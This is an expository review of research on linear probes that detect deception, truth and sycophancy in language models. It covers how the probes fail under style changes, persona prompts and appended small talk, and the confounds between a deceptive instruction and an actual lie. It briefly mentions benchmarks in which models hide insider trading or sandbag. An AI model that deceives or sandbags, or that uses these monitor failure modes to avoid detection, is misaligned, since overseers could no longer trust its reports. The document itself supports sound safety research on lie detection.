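Nearly all probe training sets are written in plain, neutral prose, so their writing style stays constant. Style is easy to vary, since one extra sentence in the prompt can make a model answer like a pirate. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tried this with deception probes, not truth probes. The study is a single-author preprint from May 2026, and Kumar later reported that a workshop at the ACL conference on computational linguistics had accepted it.

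### Near-perfect on neutral text, near chance in style

Kumar used four instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once with a system prompt (the instruction that precedes a conversation) asking for honest answers and once with a system prompt asking for deliberately false ones. Kumar trained logistic-regression probes on the activation at the last token of each answer. On unseen neutral answers, the probe at each model's best layer ranked answers from the deceptive prompt above those from the honest one with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

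For the style test, the models answered 200 of the questions in each of eight styles. They were again prompted for either an honest or a deliberately false answer, with an added instruction such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate." Kumar applied the original probes without retraining them.

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
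| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean of the eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

Changing the threshold would not fix these probes. All the answers in each test share a style, so a uniform shift in the scores cannot explain the drop in AUROC. The style must either interact with the label, as an XOR feature does, or add so much variation along the probe's direction that it obscures the difference between true and false answers.

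Kumar proposes that the probes learned slight differences in manner, such as length or hedging, between honest and false answers to neutral prompts. A style instruction would then overwrite these differences, especially in larger models, which follow such instructions more faithfully. This explanation fits the decline from 4B to 27B, but not the result for the 1B model, which followed the style instructions worst and so should have had the most robust probe.

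A comparison with a text-only classifier also counts against this explanation. Kumar trained a classifier on the word frequencies of the neutral answers. The activation probes beat its AUROC by 0.44 to 0.52, so it scored only about 0.48 to 0.56. If the probes relied on differences in manner, few of those differences showed up in word choice.

### Four styles for training, four for testing

To repair the probes, Kumar added answers in four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic) to the neutral training data for both models, and held out the other four styles for testing. The new 4B and 27B probes averaged 0.997 and 1.000 on the styles in their training data, and 0.979 and 0.983 on the held-out styles.

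The result for the 27B model is about 0.5 above the first experiment's mean of 0.485, but this difference may overstate the gain. Kumar also tested a probe trained only on neutral text in the second experiment, and it did far better than its counterpart in the first.

| Held-out style | 4B, first experiment | 4B, second, neutral training | 4B, second, four styles added | 27B, first experiment | 27B, second, neutral training | 27B, second, four styles added |
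|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespearean | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 0.534 | 0.902 | 0.999 |
| Childlike | 0.675 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.441 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Slang | 0.823 | 0.981 | 0.988 | 0.476 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Sarcastic | 0.747 | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.489 | 0.793 | 0.932 |
| Mean | 0.778 | 0.916 | 0.979 | 0.485 | 0.921 | 0.983 |

The gain from adding styles is therefore about 0.06 for both models. This is still substantial, since the share of wrongly ranked pairs falls from about 8% to 2%. Most of the gain comes from the Shakespearean and sarcastic styles, because the probes trained on the neutral style already handled childlike answers and slang almost perfectly. Sarcasm remains the hardest style, perhaps because an honest sarcastic answer can be literally false.

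Kumar attributes the discrepancy at 27B to a change of layer. The first experiment used layer 27, but Kumar selected the layer again during the augmented training, so the second used layer 34. If this explanation is right, moving up seven layers raised the mean on the held-out styles by 0.44, about seven times as much as adding four styles did.

The neutral-trained probe also improved on the 4B model, from 0.778 to 0.916. On the robotic style, it went from 0.542 to 0.993 without any styled training data. A different layer could be the reason here too. The first experiment used layer 33 of 34, but on neutral text every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996. When Kumar resampled the data, the best layer fell anywhere between 1 and 32, so a second selection could easily have picked a different one. But Kumar doesn't report a change of layer for this model, and a different sample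 of answers or another change in the procedure could also be responsible.

These numbers weaken one of Kumar's main conclusions. Kumar argues that probes on larger models are less robust only because of narrow training data, and cites as evidence that adding styles repaired the 27B probe. But in the second experiment, the neutral-trained probes already averaged 0.910 across all eight styles at 4B and 0.918 at 27B, so the larger model's disadvantage had disappeared before Kumar added any styles.

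Varied data may still have contributed through the choice of layer. If Kumar selected layer 34 using styled answers, the neutral-trained probe benefited from them indirectly. Similarly, in Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on affirmative statements did not predict which layers would fail on negated ones. To separate the effect of training data from that of layer choice, a researcher would have to train probes with and without styled data at every layer and report all the results on the held-out styles.

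Kumar also did not compare adding styles with adding an equal number of neutral answers, although more neutral data seems unlikely to help a probe that already ranks neutral answers almost perfectly. The eight styles are closely related as tests, because each adds one sentence to a prompt that asks for an honest or a false answer, and Kumar never held out that request.

### Detecting the instruction instead of the lie

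The models often failed to lie when told to. Kumar found that 29% to 41% of answers from the deceptive prompt contained the correct answer, depending on the model. For example, the 4B model answered "beaver" under both prompts when asked which mammal builds a lodge to store food and raise its young. Kumar kept such answers in the data and labelled them deceptive.

| Model | AUROC, model gave a false answer | AUROC, model gave the correct answer anyway |
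|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 1.000 | 0.998 |

A probe that detected false answers should score these correct answers like honest ones, for an AUROC of about 0.5. The correctness check is crude, since it looks for an exact string. It counted one answer as a lie for containing "World War II" instead of "WWII", and it can miss a lie that mentions the correct answer. But even if half of the supposedly correct answers were lies, a perfect detector of falsehood would reach only 0.75 on this group. The probes evidently detect something that follows from the deceptive prompt whether or not the model lies.

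Kumar calls this the "prompt regime" and considers two interpretations. The probe may detect an intention to deceive, which the model forms even when it then answers correctly, or it may detect only traces of the instruction. Kumar thinks the identical scores favour the second interpretation for the style-augmented probes as well, although the comparison covers only neutral answers. Adding styles may therefore have produced a more robust detector of the instruction to deceive rather than of deception itself.

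Kumar suggests that such a detector could flag a model operating under deceptive instructions. It may be of no use when a model deceives on its own initiative, because there is no instruction to detect. Kumar also tested the neutral-trained probes on answers that contradicted the model's estimated belief. Across the four models, their AUROC ranged from 0.147 (the 27B probe) to 0.753. Kumar did not report this test for the probes trained with added styles.

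The problem is built into a common way of training deception probes. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes the method, which comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Researchers place the same factual statement after an honest and a dishonest system prompt, then train the probe to predict which prompt preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of the statement so that the probe can't use the statement's truth. The method is meant to make the probe learn the model's intent, but the wording of the prompt predicts the label equally well.

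How far the two labels differ depends on how often the model obeys. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for data with equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions. If $d_H$ and $d_D$ are the rates at which the model lies under each, then "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" in a share

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_H) + d_D\right]$$

of the examples. If the model always obeys, the share is 1 and no amount of such data can separate the two labels. In Kumar's data, $d_D$ is about 0.59 for the 4B model by the string check. If we assume that $d_H$ is zero, the labels agree in about 80% of the examples. The remaining 20% could have taught a probe the difference, but Kumar's labels followed the instruction. In a game that *The Truth Was Never Gone* uses as a test, probes trained to predict the instruction did not consistently rank the model's actual lies above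 its honest answers.

von Klinski and colleagues tested this directly with their personas, such as a conspiracy theorist. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B wrote its correct answers as an ordinary assistant and its false answers under a persona prompt, so the prompt alone gave the label away. In the other, the researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The table shows five of the probes they compared, grouped by training data.

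| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same statement after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Honest or deceptive prompt, then the question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| True and false statements after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 |
| As above, plus true and false answers after an instruction to answer incorrectly | 0.980 | 0.976 |

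The two probes whose training prompts revealed the label fell below 0.5, while the others barely changed. Two further probes trained with contrasting prompts lost only about 0.1, so a confounded training set does not always make a probe fail.

The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own remedy. They added questions with a system prompt that told the model to answer incorrectly, supplied both a correct and an incorrect answer, and labelled each by its factual correctness. The instruction is the same for both labels, so it no longer predicts them. The same independent balancing removed the influence of the irrelevant name earlier, but a probe is much more likely to rely on this instruction. The new training set also included a third topic, chemical symbols, so the new instruction may not account for all of the rise from 0.885 to 0.976.

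Other confounders probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on three tests designed to expose particular confounders, but had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

A researcher could try a similar remedy with Kumar's data by training a probe only on answers from the deceptive prompt, labeling each one by whether it was false, and then varying the style. This would show whether adding styles also makes a detector of false answers more robust.

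### Typos, paraphrases and Yoda's word order

Evidence is mixed on whether probes for factual truth survive surface changes. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes in Qwen2-7B to detect whether TruthfulQA answers were correct. The probes still reached an AUROC of 0.926 on unseen questions when phrases such as "Simply put" were placed before the answers. This is a mild test because the answers themselves stay the same.

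Rewording the questions reduced performance much more in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026). Using the original TruthfulQA questions, the study found an "honesty direction" in five models with an AUROC of at least 0.9997. On held-out questions that were reworded with synonyms, restructured, or translated into another language and back, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59. The study concerns artificially induced dishonesty, so its direction may differ from the one an ordinary truth probe would find.

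Both studies kept the probe fixed and changed the text. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* instead trained and tested a new probe on each altered version of the data to check whether the activations still separate true from false statements at all.

The researchers used ten models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families and four datasets, including TruthfulQA and Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences. They altered the statements by adding one to five random typos to each, inserting stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, negating them, rearranging them into the word order of the Star Wars character Yoda, and translating them into French and Spanish. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a method that asks the model whether the statement is correct.

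To place these changes on a common scale, they measured the perplexity of each statement, which is high when the model finds the text improbable:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens, and $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives token $u_i$ based on the tokens before it. The researchers then fitted a line to AUROC against average perplexity. A negative slope means true and false statements become harder to separate as the text becomes less familiar. The linear probe had the following slopes.

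| Model | True and false sentences | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 | −0.64 | −0.77 | −1.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −1.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −2.14 | −1.42 | −3.35 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 | −0.52 | −0.56 | −1.20 |

OpenBookQA contains science questions that often need some reasoning, and MMLU exam questions from many subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, both kinds of probe started at an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the true and false sentences and declined as perplexity rose. Gaps in the model's knowledge do not fully explain the decline, because on MMLU questions that this model had answered correctly, AUROC was higher throughout but fell about as steeply.

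The slopes do not directly show how much AUROC each model lost. Larger models tend to assign higher probability to any text, so the same loss can occur over a narrower range of perplexity, which makes the line steeper. The slope for the 70B model therefore doesn't prove that it is the most fragile. A slope of zero doesn't prove robustness either, because a probe that never worked would also produce a flat line. The researchers therefore excluded Llama 3.2 1B, whose AUROC was only 0.59 on unaltered sentences, from their comparison of model sizes. The flat lines for Gemma are hard to interpret without the starting AUROC values.

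The drop in AUROC also depends on the kind of change. In Llama 3.1 8B, typos, punctuation and Yoda's word order lowered AUROC roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation into French and Spanish lowered AUROC more, although perplexity hardly rose. In *Truth is Universal*, by contrast, a probe trained without German lost only a few percentage points when tested on German. Errors by the automatic translator that produced the French and Spanish versions may have contributed to the larger drop, and the two studies used different statements.

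Negation had almost no effect on the new probes. This supports the earlier finding that failures on negated statements often come from the probe's direction, which more varied training data can correct. Such data is less able to fix failures on typos and translation if the activations themselves no longer separate true from false statements. Some of that loss may be unavoidable, because a typo in a name or a chemical symbol can remove the word that makes the statement true.

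## Lies the listener wants to hear: when falsehood and expectation come apart

In most training data for truth probes, the listener always expects the truth. A probe could therefore learn to detect either truth or whether a reply meets the listener's expectation, and the training data would not favour one over the other. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, a preprint from February 2026, Ying and colleagues varied this expectation in two test sets. In one, the user asks for falsehoods. In the other, the user has already stated an answer, and the model gives up its own answer to agree.

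### Five kinds of truth and two unusual kinds of lie

The ordinary data, FLEED, covers fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional truth. Typical true claims are that Peter Pan can fly, that 99 is less than 100, that humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and that a triangle has three sides. For every type except the ethical one, Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 600 true claims and turned them into false ones, for instance by inserting "not", changing a number or swapping a term. Ying and colleagues presented each claim as the probed model's reply to "Please tell me a fact." The 4,000 ethical examples come from an older dataset. Each describes an action, which the model's reply calls wrong or not wrong.

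*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) defines sycophancy as a model's tendency to align with user opinions at the expense of accuracy. To collect sycophantic lies, Ying and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B multiple-choice science and mathematics questions from MMLU and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated each question with a short biography of the user, an expert such as a physics professor at Stanford, who favoured one option. They counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to the expert's option. For the honest counterpart, they kept the question and biography but had the expert favour the model's original answer. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe cannot tell them apart by detecting agreement. The model switched only 8.5% of the time, and less often when it had been confident or correct.

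The expectation-inverted set places the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world." before Azaria and Mitchell's true and false sentences. A false sentence is now what the user asked for, so Ying and colleagues count false sentences as honest and true ones as lies.

| Test set | Honest reply | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| FLEED | Matches belief, meets expectation | Contradicts belief, violates expectation |
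| Expectation-inverted | Contradicts belief, meets expectation | Matches belief, violates expectation |
| Sycophantic | Matches belief, meets expectation | Contradicts belief, meets expectation |

The labels in the second row are debatable. By the definition of lying given at the start, a true sentence is not a lie, and a false sentence the user requested is compliance. von Klinski and colleagues instead labelled their personas' replies by factual correctness. The same behaviour could therefore make a probe pass one of these tests and fail the other.

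The last three datasets in the collection are existing benchmarks in which the model writes its own replies in a scenario that encourages deception. The model hides insider trading, deliberately underperforms on a test ("sandbagging"), or plays a character with a reason to lie.

### Good transfer among facts, little to the unusual lies

Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on activations from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the tokens of each reply. They chose the layer and the fitting method for good transfer among the FLEED types. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on unseen examples from its own domain. Probes for the five truth types also worked on one another's data. For example, the probe for definitional truth reached 0.99 on empirical claims. Transfer to the three deception benchmarks was mixed.

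On the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets, these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. Probes based on earlier studies' designs also failed on these sets, and Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar pattern. In the reverse direction, the probe trained on the expectation-inverted set had an AUROC of about 0.28 on FLEED, so it tended to rank false claims above true ones.

The construction of FLEED may have made transfer between its types easier. Gemini wrote four of the types, using the same prompt and the same method for making claims false. It inserted "not" only to make a claim false, so the word correlates with falsehood in all four types, and a probe that learned this correlation could use it on each of them. Ying and colleagues had Gemini use several kinds of change to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that spurious features may remain. The ethical examples have a different origin, so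 the shared method can't explain transfer to and from them.

The labels in the expectation-inverted set are the reverse of factual truth, so a probe that followed the facts perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that followed the user's expectation would have an AUROC of 1. If the probes' AUROC on this set is close to the reported 0.55, they followed neither. Relabelling the set by factual truth would turn 0.55 into 0.45, so the probes would also fail to detect false sentences.

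We can check whether belief and expectation alone account for these results. Let $m$ be 1 if a reply matches the model's belief and −1 if it doesn't, and let $e$ be 1 if it meets the listener's expectation and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activation is

$$h = (\alpha m,\ \beta e) + \text{noise}.$$

In FLEED, $m$ and $e$ are always equal, so a difference-of-means probe learns the direction $(\alpha, \beta)$. In the expectation-inverted set, honest replies have $m = -1$ and $e = 1$, so the probe learns $(-\alpha, \beta)$. The dot product of the two directions is $\beta^2 - \alpha^2$. If belief has the stronger signal, the dot product is negative and the expectation-inverted probe ranks FLEED claims backwards, which agrees with the 0.28.

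But the same product governs transfer in the other direction, so the FLEED probes should also fall below 0.5 on the expectation-inverted set. They should detect sycophantic lies too, because $m$ still separates these from honest replies. Neither prediction fits an AUROC of about 0.55. The signal for belief must therefore change when the user announces an opinion or asks for a performance. In the earlier sections' terms, this would be an XOR feature of truth and the social situation. It cannot show up in FLEED because every claim there answers the same request.

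The earlier *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tested the effect of such instructions more directly by having Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B judge factual statements as "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, the probes' outputs matched the answer that the instruction called for instead of the facts.

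The sycophantic set also differs from FLEED in ways unrelated to expectation. It contains exam questions with lettered options and a long biography, and the model wrote the answers. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes the hypothesis that lie detectors generalise poorly because researchers train them on lies the model did not produce. This can't fully explain the result here, because FLEED probes transferred to some of the three deception benchmarks, where the model also wrote the replies.

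### Whether the model registers the mistake it agrees with

A probe trained on sycophantic lies detects them almost perfectly, so the activations do distinguish sycophantic answers from sincere ones, but along a direction that FLEED probes miss. To find out where this separation comes from, Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have only learned to predict text. Post-training turns a base model into a chat model by teaching it to behave as an assistant.

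| Model | AUROC of FLEED probes on sycophantic lies, base | The same, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Llama 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |

The directions for factual truth and for sycophancy were also more similar in the base models than in the chat models. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. For two pairs of Qwen models, however, the difference appeared only with a much stronger penalty on large probe weights. Even the AUROC of 0.74 in the base models is too low for a useful detector.

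In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found more in common between sycophancy and other falsehoods. In twelve models from five companies, the attention heads that respond most to a user's mistaken opinion overlapped heavily with those that respond most to a false statement. Switching off the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised the rate of sycophantic answers from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements stayed at about 70%. Probes trained on sycophancy and tested on false statements had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in a fourth.

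These results conflict less with those of Ying and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies label different things. Pandey compares prompts in which the user's opinion is right with prompts in which it is wrong, and reads the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model has answered. A probe for this distinction detects false claims by the user, which is close to detecting false statements. Ying and colleagues label the model's reply by whether it departs from the model's earlier answer. A model might well represent the user's error as it represents any other error, but represent changing its own answer to agree with the user differently.

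Pandey's training experiments weaken the case for the suggested link between geometry and behaviour. Training against sycophancy reduced it by 93% in Mistral 7B and by 46% in Gemma 2 2B, but the AUROC of probes transferred between sycophancy and falsehood changed by less than 0.03.

### One probe for every domain

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all domains together. It did about as well on each domain as the best probe trained on a single domain, even on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted sets. They infer that a general truth direction exists and that training on one domain fails to find it.

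The recovery shows that one direction can rank honest replies above lies within each of these domains, which the poor transfer between pairs had left in doubt. It is weaker evidence that the domains share a concept, because the direction may combine several unrelated directions, as with the joint probe of Azizian and colleagues. Suppose that in each of ten domains, the averages for honest replies and lies are 10 units apart along a direction that no other domain uses, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A probe along the sum of the ten directions also separates the averages by 10 units, with noise of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. Its AUROC is about 0.99 in each of the ten domains and 0.5 in an eleventh.

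The FLEED types share something, because their probes transfer without joint training. For the two unusual sets, joint training doesn't show whether the probe found a shared signal or combined separate ones. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions. Testing each probe on the other kind lowered the AUROC by only 0.06 to 0.07 in Gemma 3 12B, but by 0.22 to 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on both kinds matched or slightly exceeded the in-domain scores in both models, so joint training looked equally successful whether the two kinds shared most of their signal or much less of it.

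The joint probe's target also differs from factual truth. Take the simple score $m + 2e$, which gives expectation twice the weight of belief.

| Test set | Score of honest replies | Score of lies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEED | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Expectation-inverted | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Sycophantic | 3 | 1 | 1 |

This score ranks every set perfectly according to its labels. In the second, expectation-inverted set, false sentences have the positive label, so any linear score that works there must rank them above true ones. When the model plays a dishonest character on request, the joint probe would therefore give the wrong answer to a user who wanted to flag false statements.

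The table also shows that a probe can rank the replies perfectly within each set and still not be a usable detector. An honest reply in the expectation-inverted set and a sycophantic lie both score 1, so no single threshold classifies all three sets correctly. A real probe can avoid this problem by detecting the type of prompt and shifting its scores to match. Ying and colleagues' joint probe seems to have done something similar, because accuracy depends on a threshold and its direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading.

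Testing whether the joint direction generalizes beyond its training data would require leaving out each domain in turn, as *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) does with datasets of malicious prompts. Ying and colleagues report no joint probe trained on every domain except the sycophantic set, or on every domain except the expectation-inverted set. Their main results come from five-fold cross-validation, so each probe is trained on examples from the same domains it is tested on. In one appendix caption, they describe a combined probe as performing well both in and out of distribution. The caption may refer to the three deception benchmarks, but single FLEED probes already had some success on those.

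Probes can perform considerably worse on datasets left out of training. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect the intent behind a prompt, not truth, using 29 datasets. When training and test examples came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.998. On held-out datasets, the best probe design averaged 0.918, and accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across datasets. In ordinary cross-validation the standard deviation was about 0.01, so the usual test missed nearly all of this variation.

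Ying and colleagues recommend training on data that is as diverse as possible, but warn that a detector trained this way may still miss new kinds of deception.

### Why the weighted similarity tracks transfer so closely

To explain which probes transfer, Ying and colleagues compare directions with the covariance-weighted cosine similarity $\cos_\Sigma$ introduced earlier, which equals the correlation between two probes' scores on the test data. The same two probes can therefore agree on one dataset and disagree on another. Take $w_A = (1, 3)$ and $w_B = (1, -3)$, whose ordinary cosine similarity is −0.8 whatever the data. If the data has a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the weighted similarity is $(100 - 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83$, and the probes rank most examples alike. If we swap the two variances, it becomes $(1 - 900)/(1 + 900) = -0.998$, and they rank nearly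 everything in opposite order. The two measures can differ widely in Llama 3.3 70B because its activations have 8,192 entries but fewer than 100 effective dimensions.

The weighting explains why this measure predicts transfer better than the ordinary one, but not why the relation is almost a straight line, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, derived the reason. Suppose the test set has equally many honest replies and lies, and the scores within each group follow a normal distribution. Let $s$ be the gap between the two average scores, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. Then

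$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

The comparison probe is one trained on the test domain itself. If it separates the two groups almost completely, its scores amount to the labels, and the similarity becomes the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels:

$$\cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4 + s^2}}.$$

Both quantities rise steeply around $s = 0$ and level off for large $s$. Their curvature nearly cancels when one is plotted against the other, which leaves a nearly straight line with a slope close to $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$.

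| $s$ | Weighted similarity | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.82 | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first row is for the expectation-inverted probe on FLEED. This probe's weighted similarity to a FLEED probe should be about −0.38, so the two directions are partly opposed.

In the follow-up, Ying and colleagues found the same pattern at several layers, in two smaller models, and for probes that classify gender or topics instead of truth. The weighted measure had an $R^2$ of at least 0.93 in every condition, while the ordinary one ranged from 0.06 to 0.72. With a difference-of-means probe as the comparison, the weighted measure's $R^2$ dropped to 0.79, because such a probe may be far from the best direction for the test domain.

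The derivation also shows that the 0.98 adds little to an AUROC measured directly with the labels, which the comparison probe needs anyway. The follow-up splits the data in half, so the two numbers come from different examples. But in the main truth condition, the averages of the two groups lie at least 87 standard deviations apart along the best direction in the first half. An AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a distance of only 2.3 standard deviations, so the much larger distances must reflect how closely a probe with 8,192 weights can fit its training examples. The comparison probe then serves as a substitute for the labels, and the similarity measures the transferred probe's performance on a different scale.

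The follow-up suggests that CCS, which needs no labels, could supply the comparison probe in future. The measure would then be a real forecast, provided that CCS found truth in the new domain rather than some other prominent feature.

### Removing what the domains share

If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to isolate each kind. Ying and colleagues did this by erasing information from the activations. Given a direction $v$ of length 1, they replace each activation $h$ with

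$$h' = h - (v^{T}h)\,v,$$

which removes everything that a linear probe could read along $v$ and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged.

They first trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they had five perpendicular directions. All five classified every domain well, so the general truth signal in this data lies along more than one direction. They then erased further directions common to smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth. Finally, they trained probes on one domain at a time. These remained accurate on their own domain but scored close to chance on nearly all the others.

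The last group shows that a domain contains label information that other domains lack, but it is harder to establish whether this information concerns truth. A spurious feature, such as a habit in the way Gemini wrote false fictional claims, would also separate the labels only in that domain. *Truth is Universal* found a similar remainder for statements about cities after removing its two truth directions. The experiment also can't show how prominent the domain-specific directions are in ordinary use, because Ying and colleagues found them only after erasing most of what the domains share.

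In a second experiment, Ying and colleagues looked for directions of intermediate generality. They used LEACE, which changes the activations as little as possible while making the averages of true and false examples identical, so that no linear probe can separate them better than chance. They erased one FLEED type this way, then trained new probes on every domain with the altered activations.

Performance on the erased type fell to about 0.5, while probes for the other domains remained nearly perfect on their own data. After an erasure, a probe might still transfer to some domains but fail completely on others it had handled before. If all the domains relied only on one common direction, erasing it for one type would have damaged the rest equally.

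To summarise these patterns, Ying and colleagues fitted a model in which each group of domains may share some directions, with a penalty that favours few groups. The fit gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains. From this they argue that transfer fails partly because the directions form a patchwork, and not only because training data lacks variety. The model is rough. It treats each probe's AUROC above 0.5 as a sum of non-negative contributions, so it can't represent a reversal like the 0.28. Even if the patchwork is real, more varied data may still help, because each added domain makes it more likely that a new one shares some direction with the training data, but no particular number of domains would guarantee transfer to the next.

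### Steering with the general direction

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions when it answers questions. They took 1,024 factual questions from SimpleQA Verified and paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then altered the output of layer 15 in Llama 3.1 8B along one direction at a time, away from falsehood, and measured the change in

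$$\log P(\text{correct answer}) - \log P(\text{wrong answer}).$$

Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduces the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 7%. Both effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, at about +0.10 for the specific directions and −0.11 for the general one. The useful specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

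These changes in probability are small and rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one. The test also favours directions that came from datasets of factual statements, as many of the specific ones did, because SimpleQA contains only factual questions. The general direction also had to fit sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one.

Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones that the model never uses as a unit, even though a probe can read it. The ten unrelated domains in the calculation above would produce such a direction. A probe that reads it would be good enough for monitoring the kinds of lie in its training data, but there would be no reason to expect it to detect other kinds.

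## Statements inside a conversation: when the surrounding text changes

Most truth probes are trained on single sentences with no surrounding text. In a conversation, the same sentence may have other text before and after it, and the model may be playing a role.

Attention in these models carries information only forward, so text before a claim can change every activation that follows it, while text after the claim matters only if the probe reads a later token.

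### A false claim followed by small talk

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, studied probes that always read the last token. They took 5,202 true and false statements from the *Truth is Universal* data and put each into three short conversation formats that end with the assistant making the claim. They then made longer versions in which unrelated small talk follows the claim. The replies were scripted, so the probes detect false statements rather than intentional lies.

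In Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, linear probes trained on plain statements worked well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Training on short conversations didn't help, so the conversational layout was not the cause. TTPD, the classifier from *Truth is Universal* that handles negation, also failed. A uniform shift in the scores can't explain the failure, because Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had subtracted the average activation of each format and topic.

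In the plane where activations from the short conversations varied most, activations from the longer conversations covered a much smaller area. The last token may carry little information about the earlier claim, or it may carry that information along other directions. More varied training data could fix only the second problem.

To fix this, they ended every conversation, in training and in testing, with the same phrase, a request to consider truth and lies in the conversation. Accuracy on the longer conversations rose greatly for every format in both models. A control phrase, a request for the number of letters, also helped, but less, so part of the gain came from making the last words identical and the rest from asking about truth. The truth phrase slightly lowered transfer between some of the short formats.

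### Fixing the ending or varying it in training

A probe trained on many different endings may learn to ignore them. It doesn't need to learn this if every conversation ends with the same fixed phrase. Adding the phrase requires no labelled examples of new endings, and it can bring information to the last token that was barely there before, which changing the probe's training data cannot do. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens did not compare the phrase with training on a mixture of short and long conversations, so it is unclear which works better.

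A fixed phrase also has drawbacks. The monitor has to run the model on the added text, and it gets one score for the whole conversation instead of one for each claim. Poulis and colleagues found that even simple instructions to evaluate correctness change the geometry of truth directions and how well probes generalise. The phrase also standardises only the end of the text. In the persona test by von Klinski and colleagues, the probe trained with the fixed question "Did you lie?" still failed when both answers followed the same persona prompt.

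A simpler option is to always apply the probe to the token at the end of the claim. The small talk then has no effect on the activation, which is the same as in the short conversation, where the probes worked well. But the monitor has to find the claims, and it may miss deception that builds up over several sentences.

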